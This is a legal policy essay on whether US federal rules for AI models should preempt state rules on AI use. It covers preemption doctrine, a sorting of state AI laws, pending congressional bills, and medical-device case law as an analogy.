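# Should national rules for AI models override state rules on how AI is used?

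## How national law can displace state law, and where AI rules stand

In the United States, both Congress and the state legislatures can make rules for AI. When a national rule conflicts with a state rule, the national rule displaces it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has wide freedom to decide how much state law a new statute preempts. Much of the argument over AI depends on the distinction between model rules and use rules. Model rules put duties on developers, the companies that train or substantially modify AI models, about how they train, test, document, secure or release those models. Use rules govern what people and organisations do with AI, such as screening job applicants, offering therapy or impersonating somebody.

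Suppose a state requires every company that offers a chatbot to children to stop it from encouraging self-harm. Congress then requires the developers of the most capable models to run specified tests on them before release, and forbids states from adding to those duties. A small company runs a homework chatbot on a large developer's model. Its engineers find that filters catch only some of the harmful conversations, and that the reliable fix is to retrain the model, which only the developer can do. The developer objects that the state is regulating its model, which Congress has forbidden. The state replies that its law regulates products for children and doesn't mention models.

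Both descriptions are accurate, so the wording of the national law matters a great deal. Should national rules for models override state rules on how AI is used, and if so, which ones? The homework chatbot is invented, but state rules like the one in the example are already common. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) describes a growing number of states that restrict how chatbots may interact with people, especially children.

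### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even when state law conflicts with it. Courts applying the clause ask what Congress intended, looking first at the statute's text. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) divide the case law into two branches.

Express preemption comes from the words of a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court held that those words stopped a state from enforcing guidelines on fare advertising.

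Small changes in a federal statute's wording have large effects on which state laws it displaces. "Related to" is broad, and "covering" is narrower. Under a railway safety statute that used "covering", federal speed limits blocked a claim that a train was going too fast. A claim over poor warning devices at the same crossing survived because the federal rules did not deal with those devices fully enough. Another common phrase bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. That phrase displaced California's slaughterhouse rules even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both governments at once.

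Courts infer implied preemption when the text of a federal law does not settle whether it displaces state law. Implied preemption also comes in two kinds. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to legislate, even with laws that agree with the federal ones. For example, Arizona could not make it a state crime to break a federal rule on the registration of foreigners. Conflict preemption applies where the two laws clash. Sometimes a company cannot obey both. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado in that state. In other cases a company can obey both, but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, Massachusetts restricted state purchases from firms trading with Burma, which interfered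 with the limited sanctions Congress had chosen.

The Court interprets "impossible" broadly in these cases. Makers of generic drugs argued that they could not add a warning required by state law because federal law tied their labels to those of the brand-name drug. Adkins and colleagues recount that the Court rejected the counterarguments that the makers could have asked the regulator for help or stopped selling the drug. An AI developer facing contradictory federal and state duties would therefore not lose its defence merely because it could have withdrawn from the state.

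The presumption against preemption favors state law. Under it, courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers (their general authority over health, safety and welfare) unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". In 2009 the Supreme Court invoked the presumption and let a patient sue a brand-name drug maker over an inadequate warning. Two years later it ruled for generic makers without mentioning the presumption. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute contains an express preemption clause, and lower courts have disagreed about that since.

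In theory, the presumption against displacing state law should favour state rules on therapy, hiring and children more than state rules on how a company trains a model. In *AI Federalism*, the legal researcher Bullock (2025) offers a similar rule of thumb, that the states' case is strongest on local matters of health and safety, and the national government's is strongest on interstate commerce and national security. Bullock puts the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, largely on the national side. But a drafter who wants a state law to survive would be unwise to rely on the presumption, because the Court applies it so unevenly.

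Congress can also decide whether states may set stricter rules than the national one. A national rule that states may exceed is called a floor. For example, the federal statute on electronic fund transfers leaves in place state laws that protect consumers more. A ceiling is a national rule that states may not exceed, such as the meat inspection statute behind the California slaughterhouse case. Either can come with a savings clause, which lists the state laws or lawsuits that the statute leaves in force. Under the savings clause in the federal boat safety statute, a builder that meets the federal standards can still be sued.

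A savings clause may not protect a state-law claim from implied preemption. A federal car safety statute had a savings clause much like the boat clause, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court held that the statute's express preemption clause did not reach an injury claim against the carmaker, partly because of the savings clause. But it held that implied preemption defeated the claim anyway. A drafter who writes a narrow preemption clause and a broad savings clause has therefore dealt with only express preemption.

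### Why a jury verdict can count as a state "requirement"

A jury's award of damages can be seen as a state requirement, like a statute or regulation, because it rests on a duty that state law imposes. This is so even though the award orders only one company to pay one person. A tort claim is a private lawsuit for compensation for harm caused by carelessness or a defective product, and it succeeds only if the company broke such a duty. In a failure-to-warn claim, the duty is to give a warning that the product lacked. A statute requiring the same warning would impose the same duty, with a different penalty for breaking it.

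The Supreme Court has reasoned this way for decades. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, its June 2026 ruling on a weedkiller, the parties agreed that state tort duties count as state labelling requirements. The plaintiff mainly argued that the label should have carried a cancer warning, and a duty to include that warning sets a standard for the label.

A duty enforced through damages can be a requirement even though a company is free to pay and change nothing, as it might after one small award. What the company does after losing has little bearing on whether it had a duty in the first place. A company can also pay a fine and change nothing, but the rule behind the fine is still a requirement.

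A preemption clause can end lawsuits without mentioning them. Adkins and colleagues report that "requirements" includes duties under judge-made law unless something in the statute indicates otherwise. The Court read "a law or regulation", the phrase in the boat safety statute, to exclude those duties for three reasons: the word "a" suggested a discrete enactment, "regulation" would have been redundant if "law" covered everything, and the savings clause supported the same reading. Whether "standards" includes such duties depends on its context.

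Some state suits survive even when federal law bars state "requirements" that add to or differ from its own. If a state duty matches a federal one, an injured person can collect damages for breach of the state duty, even where federal law provides none. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. Because it depends on a matching federal duty, a national law for AI models that imposed few duties but broadly banned state "requirements" would leave injured people with very little to sue on.

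### One product, from developer to user

The homework chatbot passes through several hands, and a rule can attach at each of them.

Laws passed in California and New York in 2025 require the developers of large advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. In 2026 the Illinois legislature approved a bill that would add an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. These are rules on models, and they bind the developer whether the model is used in a homework app or a bank.

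The company that builds the chatbot is the deployer, because it offers the system to the public. A state can require it to check ages, tell children that they are talking to a machine, or block certain conversations. If the company retrains the model heavily enough, it also becomes a developer and takes on a second set of duties. The student is the user, and would break a use rule by, for example, having the chatbot impersonate a teacher. If the student is harmed, the parents may bring a tort claim against the deployer, the developer or both.

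Many large developers are also deployers because they offer their own chatbots. A clause that bars state duties "on developers" might therefore shield their chatbots as well as their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises a similar concern about the leading House bill, whose savings clauses might not hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

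The other complication, as in the opening example, is that a duty placed on the deployer creates pressure to change the model. Courts have dealt with this kind of indirect effect in nuclear power cases. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet the Supreme Court let a whistleblower sue a nuclear laboratory for retaliation, even though such suits might affect the laboratory's safety decisions. The Court held that a state law enters the field only if its effect on those decisions is "direct and substantial". It had earlier upheld punitive damages for a worker contaminated with plutonium, which put far more pressure on safety decisions. In a natural gas case, federal law did not displace state antitrust law, partly because the state law applied to all businesses rather than targeting gas companies.

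If judges applied this reasoning to AI, a state's general consumer-protection law would be fairly safe. A chatbot law that a company could satisfy with filters and age checks would probably survive too, but one that companies could satisfy only by retraining the model would be less likely to. These are analogies from implied preemption, however, and Congress can override them with a sentence in a statute.

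### Where matters stand in early December 2026

Congress has passed no statute that preempts state AI law. In May 2025, the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all state AI laws, without setting national rules to replace them. The ban's backers later shortened it to five years and tied it to broadband funding, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

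The executive branch has since tried other routes. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework urging Congress to preempt them. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor this agency has the power to erase state law. It is surely right about the order, since an instruction to file lawsuits displaces no state law until a court agrees. Its point about the agency needs qualifying. An agency's decisions can displace state law when Congress has given them that effect, as the weedkiller case confirmed, but a policy statement is not a binding decision under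 such a statute.

State law therefore remains in force, and more is coming. ABC News reported that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its broad 2024 AI statute in May with a narrower one built around notices, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The litigation may have weakened Colorado's law without preempting it.

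Congress is considering several competing proposals. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House discussion draft. Its two sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte's office describes the act as part of a wider legislative framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a ban on new state obligations for developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. By November, Trahan was instead calling for a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in place. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*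 (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

These bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported the Senate result on election night, and Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, put the party's totals at no fewer than 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. Democratic control makes a federal floor more likely but does not guarantee one. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so a bill will probably need some Republican support, and President Trump, whose order targets state AI laws, can veto it.

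### What a drafter has to decide

Whoever writes or amends the clause faces these decisions, roughly in this order, since each depends on the ones before it.

1. Sort the state laws. Some bind developers, others bind deployers or users, and a few do both in a single section.
2. Decide what national rule will replace any law that falls, and whether an agency will review models or merely collect documents about them. Bullock argues that preemption should reach only as far as the national policy that comes with it.
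3. Weigh what companies would save under one rule against what the country would lose if states stopped trying different ones.
4. Settle whether people harmed by AI can still sue, and put the answer in the text. Otherwise a word such as "requirements" may settle it by accident.
5. Choose the clause itself: a floor or a ceiling, its key verb, its savings clauses, any expiry date, and what it does about implied preemption.
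6. Try the draft on actual disputes, the homework chatbot included, before anyone votes on it.

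## Sorting state AI laws into rules for models and rules for use

A national law that overrides state rules for models but not state rules for use needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Many state statutes contain both, so it makes more sense to sort individual duties than whole statutes. A duty here means one thing that one kind of company must do.

### Three questions for each duty

1. Who bears the duty: the developer, the deployer or the user?
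2. What act triggers it? Training, testing or releasing a model points to a model rule. Offering a product to customers, or using one to decide something about a person, points to a use rule.
3. Can the company comply without changing the model?

Answering the last question requires a definition of "model". *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state AI bills from the International Center for Law & Economics, defines it as the core software, a set of numbers called weights that training produces. The "system" is the whole product around the model, including its interface and guardrails. Under these definitions, retraining changes the model, while adding a filter, a warning or an age check changes only the system.

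The event that triggers a duty usually matters most in classifying it. A duty is a model rule if training or releasing a model triggers it, even when compliance takes only paperwork, such as publishing a safety report before release. It is a use rule if offering or using a product triggers it and the company can comply with filters, notices, staff or age checks. Asking whether compliance requires changing the model helps identify duties that look like use rules but that a company can obey only by retraining. In practice, those duties work like model rules, and whoever writes the national law has to decide about them separately.

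The biggest developers also sell products, so knowing which company a law covers does little to show whether it is a rule for models or a rule for use. If a duty would still apply to a company that licensed its model from somebody else, the duty is tied to the product and is probably a use rule.

### Eight laws, sorted

California's SB 53 is an example of a model rule. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who develops such a model must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses before or at release, and must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue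 must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon.

SB 53 requires a company to deliver any safeguard it promises in its framework. The company might have to change its model to do so, although the law never orders retraining.

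New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same outline. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both give developers 72 hours to report an incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. SB 315 is now law, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists all three states as having enacted frontier legislation. New York's duties begin in January 2027.

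California's AB 2013 is harder to classify, but it belongs with the model rules because it requires developers to publish documentation about the data used in training. The difficulty is that the duty arises whenever a developer makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians, according to a legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). That sounds like offering a product.

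| Law | Who bears the duty | What triggers it | Can the company comply without changing the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for large ones | Training or releasing a model, or a safety incident | Mostly yes, through reports and a published framework | Model rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | As in California, with faster incident reports | Mostly yes | Model rule |
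| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | As in New York, plus regular audits of large developers | Mostly yes | Model rule |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI, including companies that substantially modify it | Making the system public | Yes, by publishing documents about training data | Model rule |
| Colorado's May 2026 law (notice duties) | Companies that use AI in decisions about people | Using AI in such a decision | Yes, by giving notice | Use rule |
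| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Companies that offer the chatbots | Offering one to the public | Mostly yes, through protocols, reminders and filters | Use rule |
| Nevada AB 406 (AI therapy) | AI companies, therapists and schools | Offering or using AI as mental health care | Yes, by ending that use | Use rule |
| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring tools) | Employers and employment agencies | Using a tool to screen people for a job or promotion | Yes, through a yearly bias audit and notices | Use rule |

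Several of the use rules also involve the model. New York City requires an independent auditor to test a hiring tool for bias before an employer uses it. This is still a use rule because the duty falls on the employer, only the tool's use in hiring triggers it, and the law sets no score that the tool has to reach. A national clause that displaced every state law about "testing AI" would displace this one too, which is a good reason not to sort laws by keyword.

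Colorado's original 2024 act put duties of care on both developers and deployers, so it would have had to be split into rules for models and rules for use. Its replacement relies on notices. A lender does not have to change its software to tell an applicant that software helped decide the case, but the notice will be informative only if the developer has told the lender something about how the system works.

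SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) describes as systems that simulate human-like relationships. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), companies must tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and have protocols for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. They must also prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Most of these duties concern the system around the model. The ban on explicit material comes closest to regulating the model itself, since a company could comply by adding filters, retraining the model or both.

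Nevada's law restricts the use of AI for mental health care. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of such laws, includes it in a list called the "AI Terrible Ten". Whatever its merits, the law is easy to classify as a rule for use, because a company can stop offering a model as a therapist and keep selling the same model for everything else.

### How many state laws fall on each side

Most state activity seems to concern how AI is used. The International Center for Law & Economics sorted state AI bills using a distinction much like the one between model rules and use rules, and found that roughly three-quarters of the bills it examined focused on downstream uses.

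The centre argued for a federal moratorium on state AI laws in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*. Its director of innovation policy, Stout (2025), argued in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* that the costs of differing state rules strengthen the case for preemption. The centre supports that case with the three-quarters figure, which it uses to reassure people that a national law would leave most state law in place. This is only true of a national law confined to models. The ban that the House approved in 2025 would have applied to the three-quarters as well.

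The centre's summary reports the share but not the number of bills behind it. The survey also covers bills, and MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* reports that less than 15% of bills become law on average. The figure is therefore worth comparing with other counts.

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, found 136 AI-related laws enacted in 2025. Its report *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that only 26 placed a mandate on private developers or deployers, and 16 of those bound deployers. The other 110 mostly dealt with deepfakes or government's own use of AI, or imposed no duty. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) put 42% of 210 bills with obligations for industry under specific uses or contexts, 29% under specific technologies and 24% under liability and accountability. These categories don't correspond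 exactly to models and uses, since a bill about a technology could be either. But in the main report, *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), bills on frontier or foundation models made up only 2.9% of the total.

The pattern continued this year. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots or similar systems, and at least six dealt with health insurers' use of AI. Illinois was the only state about to enact a full frontier-model law.

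The survey is probably right that use rules dominate, but the exact share depends on who classifies the laws. MultiState listed some companion-chatbot laws as mandates on developers. Under the procedure above, most of those laws would count as use rules because they apply to whoever offers the chatbot. With only 26 laws in the sample, reclassifying a few changes the percentages a lot.

The number of laws is also a poor measure of their importance. SB 53 applies to only a few companies, but those companies supply models to thousands of others. Overriding it would affect more products than overriding a dozen narrow laws on AI in schools.

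The survey includes two caveats. First, a bill's label may mislead. A fraud statute might make developers jointly liable for what criminals do with their models, so that a victim could collect the whole loss from the developer. The centre counts such a statute as a model rule in practice because it pushes developers to build their models differently. Second, even a genuine use rule can burden interstate commerce, and courts will look at its substance whatever the state calls it.

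The first caveat is important, but it goes too far if any financial pressure on design is enough to make a law a rule for models, because nearly every rule about a product puts some pressure on its designers. A narrower test is whether retraining the model is the only way to comply, which engineers can help a court decide.

### Duties that resist sorting

California nearly enacted a use rule that, for some companies, only the developer could have satisfied. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. An analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* cites encouraging children to harm themselves and engaging in sexually explicit interactions as examples. The bill regulated offering a product, so it looks like a use rule. But filters miss some of this conduct, and a company that knows this can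 foresee the harm. The homework-chatbot company from the opening example would have had to get the developer to retrain the model, and even that might have failed, since no training method guarantees that a model will never produce a certain kind of answer.

A company with mostly adult customers could avoid the bill's requirements more easily, by checking ages and turning children away. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 for roughly this reason. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), he warned in his veto message that the bill might in effect ban children from using conversational bots.

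A company could therefore have obeyed AB 1064 without changing the model if giving up a group of customers counts as compliance, but not otherwise. Counting it seems fair when the state wants to end a use, as Nevada does with AI therapy, but less fair when the state wants the use to continue safely. A company can always leave a market, so if leaving always counted, every use rule would pass the test. The national law should specify whether leaving counts, because a court could reasonably decide either way.

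California's next attempt, SB 1119, was easier to sort as a rule for use because companies can comply without changing the model. The law, which Newsom signed in September 2026, limits the time that minors can spend with chatbots and requires safety plans, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Companies must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

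One part of SB 1119 is harder to classify. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that the assessment is annual and that companies must submit to an independent audit. By the three questions, this is a use rule, because it binds whoever offers the chatbot and the assessment itself doesn't change the model. A national clause that sorted duties by whether they fall before or after deployment might treat it as a model rule instead. The House discussion draft of June 2026 defined development as a developer's acts before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). For a company that builds its own chatbot, those acts would include this assessment.

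A law's category can also change as technology improves. Suppose a state requires chatbots to block nearly all sexual content aimed at minors. If today's filters catch too little of it, complying requires retraining the model, so the law works like a rule for models. The deployer could comply alone if next year's filters catch almost everything. The law's category can therefore change while its wording stays the same, so a court's ruling in one case might not be a reliable guide to the next.

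#### A deployer that fine-tunes

Suppose the homework company fine-tunes a developer's model, meaning it trains the model further, on its own tutoring conversations. California's two model laws apply differently to this company. AB 2013 covers substantial modifications, including fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does, so the company would have to publish documentation about its training data.

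SB 53 is less clear, but the better reading is that it does not cover the homework company. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet its threshold when training a frontier model. If the company's fine-tuning takes 10^21 operations, the company has used one hundred-thousandth of that amount. The text is unclear because the threshold counts the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, which could be read to make anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model a frontier developer.

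That is a sensible result, since the homework company doesn't know how the original model was made and couldn't write a useful report about it. But fine-tuning can weaken safeguards that the developer trained into the model, and the company that did the fine-tuning is best placed to test the result. A national law could treat such a company as a developer for the changes it makes and as a deployer for everything else. The original developer would then keep its duties for the model as released.

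#### A company that is both developer and deployer

OpenAI trains models and also offers ChatGPT to the public. The licensing check can classify most of its duties. SB 53 applies to OpenAI because it trains frontier models, and would not apply to a company that only licensed one. SB 1119 applies because OpenAI offers a chatbot. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 1119 defined the operators it covers as those who make a companion chatbot available to users in the state, which includes the homework company. OpenAI's duty to alert parents is therefore a use rule, even though it falls on a developer.

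State laws are harder to sort when one bill contains both kinds of duty. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes 2026 bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that added child-protection duties, such as publishing a plan for children's safety, to rules for frontier developers. Such a plan mostly covers how a company runs its chatbot. But the bills impose it on companies because of the models they train, so a developer could argue that the whole statute regulates models. A legislature that wants its child-protection duties to survive preemption would do better to put them in a separate act that covers everyone who offers a chatbot to children.

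#### Models that anyone can modify

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download a model, alter it and run it on their own computers. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, so a developer that publishes the weights of a new frontier model must also publish a report about the model.

A developer loses most of its control over a model after releasing it for others to download. It can't add a filter to a copy on somebody else's machine or send an alert to a parent. Such duties only make sense for the company that offers the modified product or for the person using it. When someone runs a model at home to impersonate a neighbour, there may be no deployer, and the state can then apply only rules for users, such as a law against fraud.

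Open weights also affect the retraining question. If the homework company licenses a closed model, a state duty that only retraining can satisfy puts pressure on the developer. If the company has downloaded the weights, it can retrain its own copy without involving the developer, so the state law interferes much less with national control of models. But if a state held developers to a standard like the one in AB 1064, the rule might amount to a ban on publishing weights, because users can remove the safeguards and almost any capable open model is therefore foreseeably capable of harm. Calling such a rule child protection would not exempt it from national override.

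### Does the split make sense if safety depends on context?

A more basic objection to sorting laws this way is that the same model output can be useful or harmful. A fluent email can be an advertisement or the start of a fraud, and facts about drug doses can help a nurse or endanger a teenager in crisis. Nobody can predict which will happen by testing the model alone, because it depends on who is using the model and what the product around it does. If so, a national regulator that looks only at models will miss a lot of harm, and a state that looks only at uses will often lack information that only developers have.

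The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state AI laws do not neatly separate development from deployment, and that some require documentation or risk assessments before deployment for systems that employers later use. If the federal government took over the rules for developers and left the rules for employers to the states, a law that depended on both could stop working.

The objection is right about everyday harms such as unfair hiring, but it is weaker for the dangers that SB 53 covers. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon is dangerous in nearly any product, and a state rule for homework apps would do little to reduce that danger. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, also see the case for federal rules as strongest for model development, while most state rules target particular uses.

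Governments may still be able to divide the work. The safety of a car journey depends on the car, the driver and the road together, yet the national government sets safety standards for new cars while states license drivers and set speed limits. The research group LawAI notes that the airline deregulation statute left liability law in place. Pesticide law combines a national label with state control over use. None of these divisions is perfectly clear, as the dispute over fare advertising showed, but the airline statute has lasted for decades.

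Some of AI's strongest commercial backers accept the division in principle. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the venture capital firm a16z argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses. But a16z, which has investments to protect, also thinks that proposals in California and New York impose costs far beyond those states' borders, so accepting the division evidently doesn't settle where to draw the line.

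How much sorting error is tolerable depends on how many important laws are close to the line between rules for models and rules for use. Many laws are easy to classify. An article in Lawfare gives the example of a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI, which has no chance of changing how laboratories build their models. The same is true of a rule requiring employers to tell applicants about a hiring tool.

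Chatbot laws are much harder to sort, and they are the busiest area of state AI legislation. Brennen counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, and the 14 that passed came from six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Congress would be unwise to let the survival of those laws depend on a judge's view of how well filters work. It could keep the general split between rules for models and rules for use, and still name the duties that states may keep imposing on chatbot companies.

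## Medical devices: what federal approval did to lawsuits and safety

Congress has written a law that sets national rules for a technical product but lets others decide much of how it is used. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to review the riskiest new devices before sale. The law's preemption clause displaced state safety rules that differed from the federal ones. Doctors remained free to use a device for purposes the FDA had never reviewed. The clause did not mention injury lawsuits, and the courts took until 2008 to settle most of its effect on them.

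### The 1976 statute

Before 1976, new drugs needed FDA approval, but the agency could not keep a new medical device off the market, and regulating devices was left to the states. A 1976 statute changed this, and the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the leading case on it, describe the background. About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, between 1970 and 1974. A House committee report linked it to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages by the middle of 1975, and by early 1976 women had filed more than 500 lawsuits seeking over $400 million. California had begun requiring its own approval of new devices in 1970, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on medical devices.

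Congress responded with federal oversight and a preemption clause, section 360k(a). Under the clause, no state may "establish or continue in effect" a medical device requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement that applies to the same device. The clause applies only to state requirements that relate to the device's safety or effectiveness, or to something else the federal requirement covers. The wording is close to the phrase that displaced California's slaughterhouse rules.

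The next subsection lets the FDA exempt a state rule that is stricter than the federal one or that "compelling local conditions" make necessary. The House report named California's rules as an example of what the agency should allow to continue. But by 1995 the FDA's regulations listed only 22 exemptions, all for state laws on the sale of hearing aids. Letting an agency grant waivers to states might likewise do little to soften a national AI law.

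### A 1,200-hour review and a 20-hour one

The statute sorts devices by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, and Class II includes powered wheelchairs. Class III, which includes replacement heart valves, is for devices that sustain life, are important in preventing serious harm to health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk.

A new Class III device is supposed to go through premarket approval, the FDA's full safety review. The manufacturer submits every study it knows of, a full account of the device's components and how it works, a description of the factory methods and the proposed label. The FDA may consult outside experts or ask for more data. It weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks, so it can approve a dangerous device if the alternatives are worse. Under a special procedure for humanitarian devices, it once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer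 than half of the children using it survived. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

Most devices do not go through premarket approval. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on sale until the FDA reviewed them. To keep their makers from having a monopoly, it also allowed new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. This lighter route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the original act. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) clearance. Both figures came from a 1987 congressional hearing, so the 1,200-hour figure was already two decades old when the Court cited it again in *Riegel*.

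Congress had expected the lighter route to be temporary, but the FDA couldn't keep up with full reviews. A 1983 House report found that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new Class III devices had entered the market as substantial equivalents. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices of all classes through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32, about 1% of the total.

The cost to companies also differs. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms, whose own estimates averaged $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for 510(k).

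### Why a cleared pacemaker gave no protection

Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker that failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared that lead through 510(k) in 1982 and had warned Medtronic in the clearance letter not to present this as official approval. Lohr and her husband sued under Florida law, and Medtronic argued that section 360k barred the whole case.

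The Supreme Court let all of the claims before it go ahead. The FDA had compared the lead's design with older designs but had never required a particular design, so there was no federal design requirement for a Florida jury to contradict. The lead's equivalence to older ones was also weak evidence that it was safe, because the older ones might have been dangerous too.

The federal manufacturing and labelling rules that applied to the lead also applied to nearly every other device. The Court relied on an FDA regulation under which federal law overrides a state requirement only if the federal requirement is specific to the particular device. If Lohr could prove that Medtronic had broken a federal rule, she could win damages under Florida law for breach of a matching state duty, which is the origin of the parallel claim in device law.

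The justices disagreed about the word "requirement". Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, thought Congress had mainly meant state statutes and regulations, and pointed out that Congress could have ended lawsuits far more plainly by barring any state "remedy". The other five concluded that the duties behind negligence and strict-liability claims were requirements too. Lohr therefore won largely because the FDA had done little to examine her device, which left patients whose devices it had examined closely with a weaker case for being allowed to sue.

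### Patients cannot sue over lies to the FDA

Five years later, in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court barred a different kind of claim. The FDA had twice refused to clear AcroMed's bone screws for spinal surgery. With the help of a consultant, Buckman, AcroMed then split the device into plates and screws and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them in 1986. Surgeons used the screws in spines anyway, and about 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many of the patients argued that the companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use, and that they would not have received the screws without the lie.

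All nine justices agreed that these claims failed. The majority relied on implied preemption. Congress had given the FDA its own ways of punishing fraud, including fines, seizures and prosecutions, and had let only the federal government enforce the statute. The majority worried that state fraud suits would interfere with the agency's decisions about when to use those powers. It also worried that companies afraid of a later jury verdict might send the agency large amounts of paperwork it didn't want, or stop seeking clearance for devices that also had other beneficial uses.

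The worry about paperwork is reasonable, but after *Buckman*, a patient who suspects that a company misled the FDA's reviewers has to rely on the FDA to act. This is a problem because the quality of an agency's review depends on the information it receives, much of which comes from the company under review.

### Riegel: the catheter that the FDA had approved

Charles Riegel had an operation in 1996 to widen a blocked heart artery. His doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter, a thin tube with a balloon that inflates inside the artery. The label warned against using it in arteries like Riegel's and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife Donna sued under New York law, claiming among other things that Medtronic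 had designed, labelled and made the catheter badly.

This catheter had premarket approval, and that decided the case. The Court asked two questions, which follow the wording of section 360k:

1. Has the federal government established requirements that apply to this device?
2. If so, do the patient's claims rest on state requirements that relate to safety or effectiveness and that are different from the federal ones, or additional to them?

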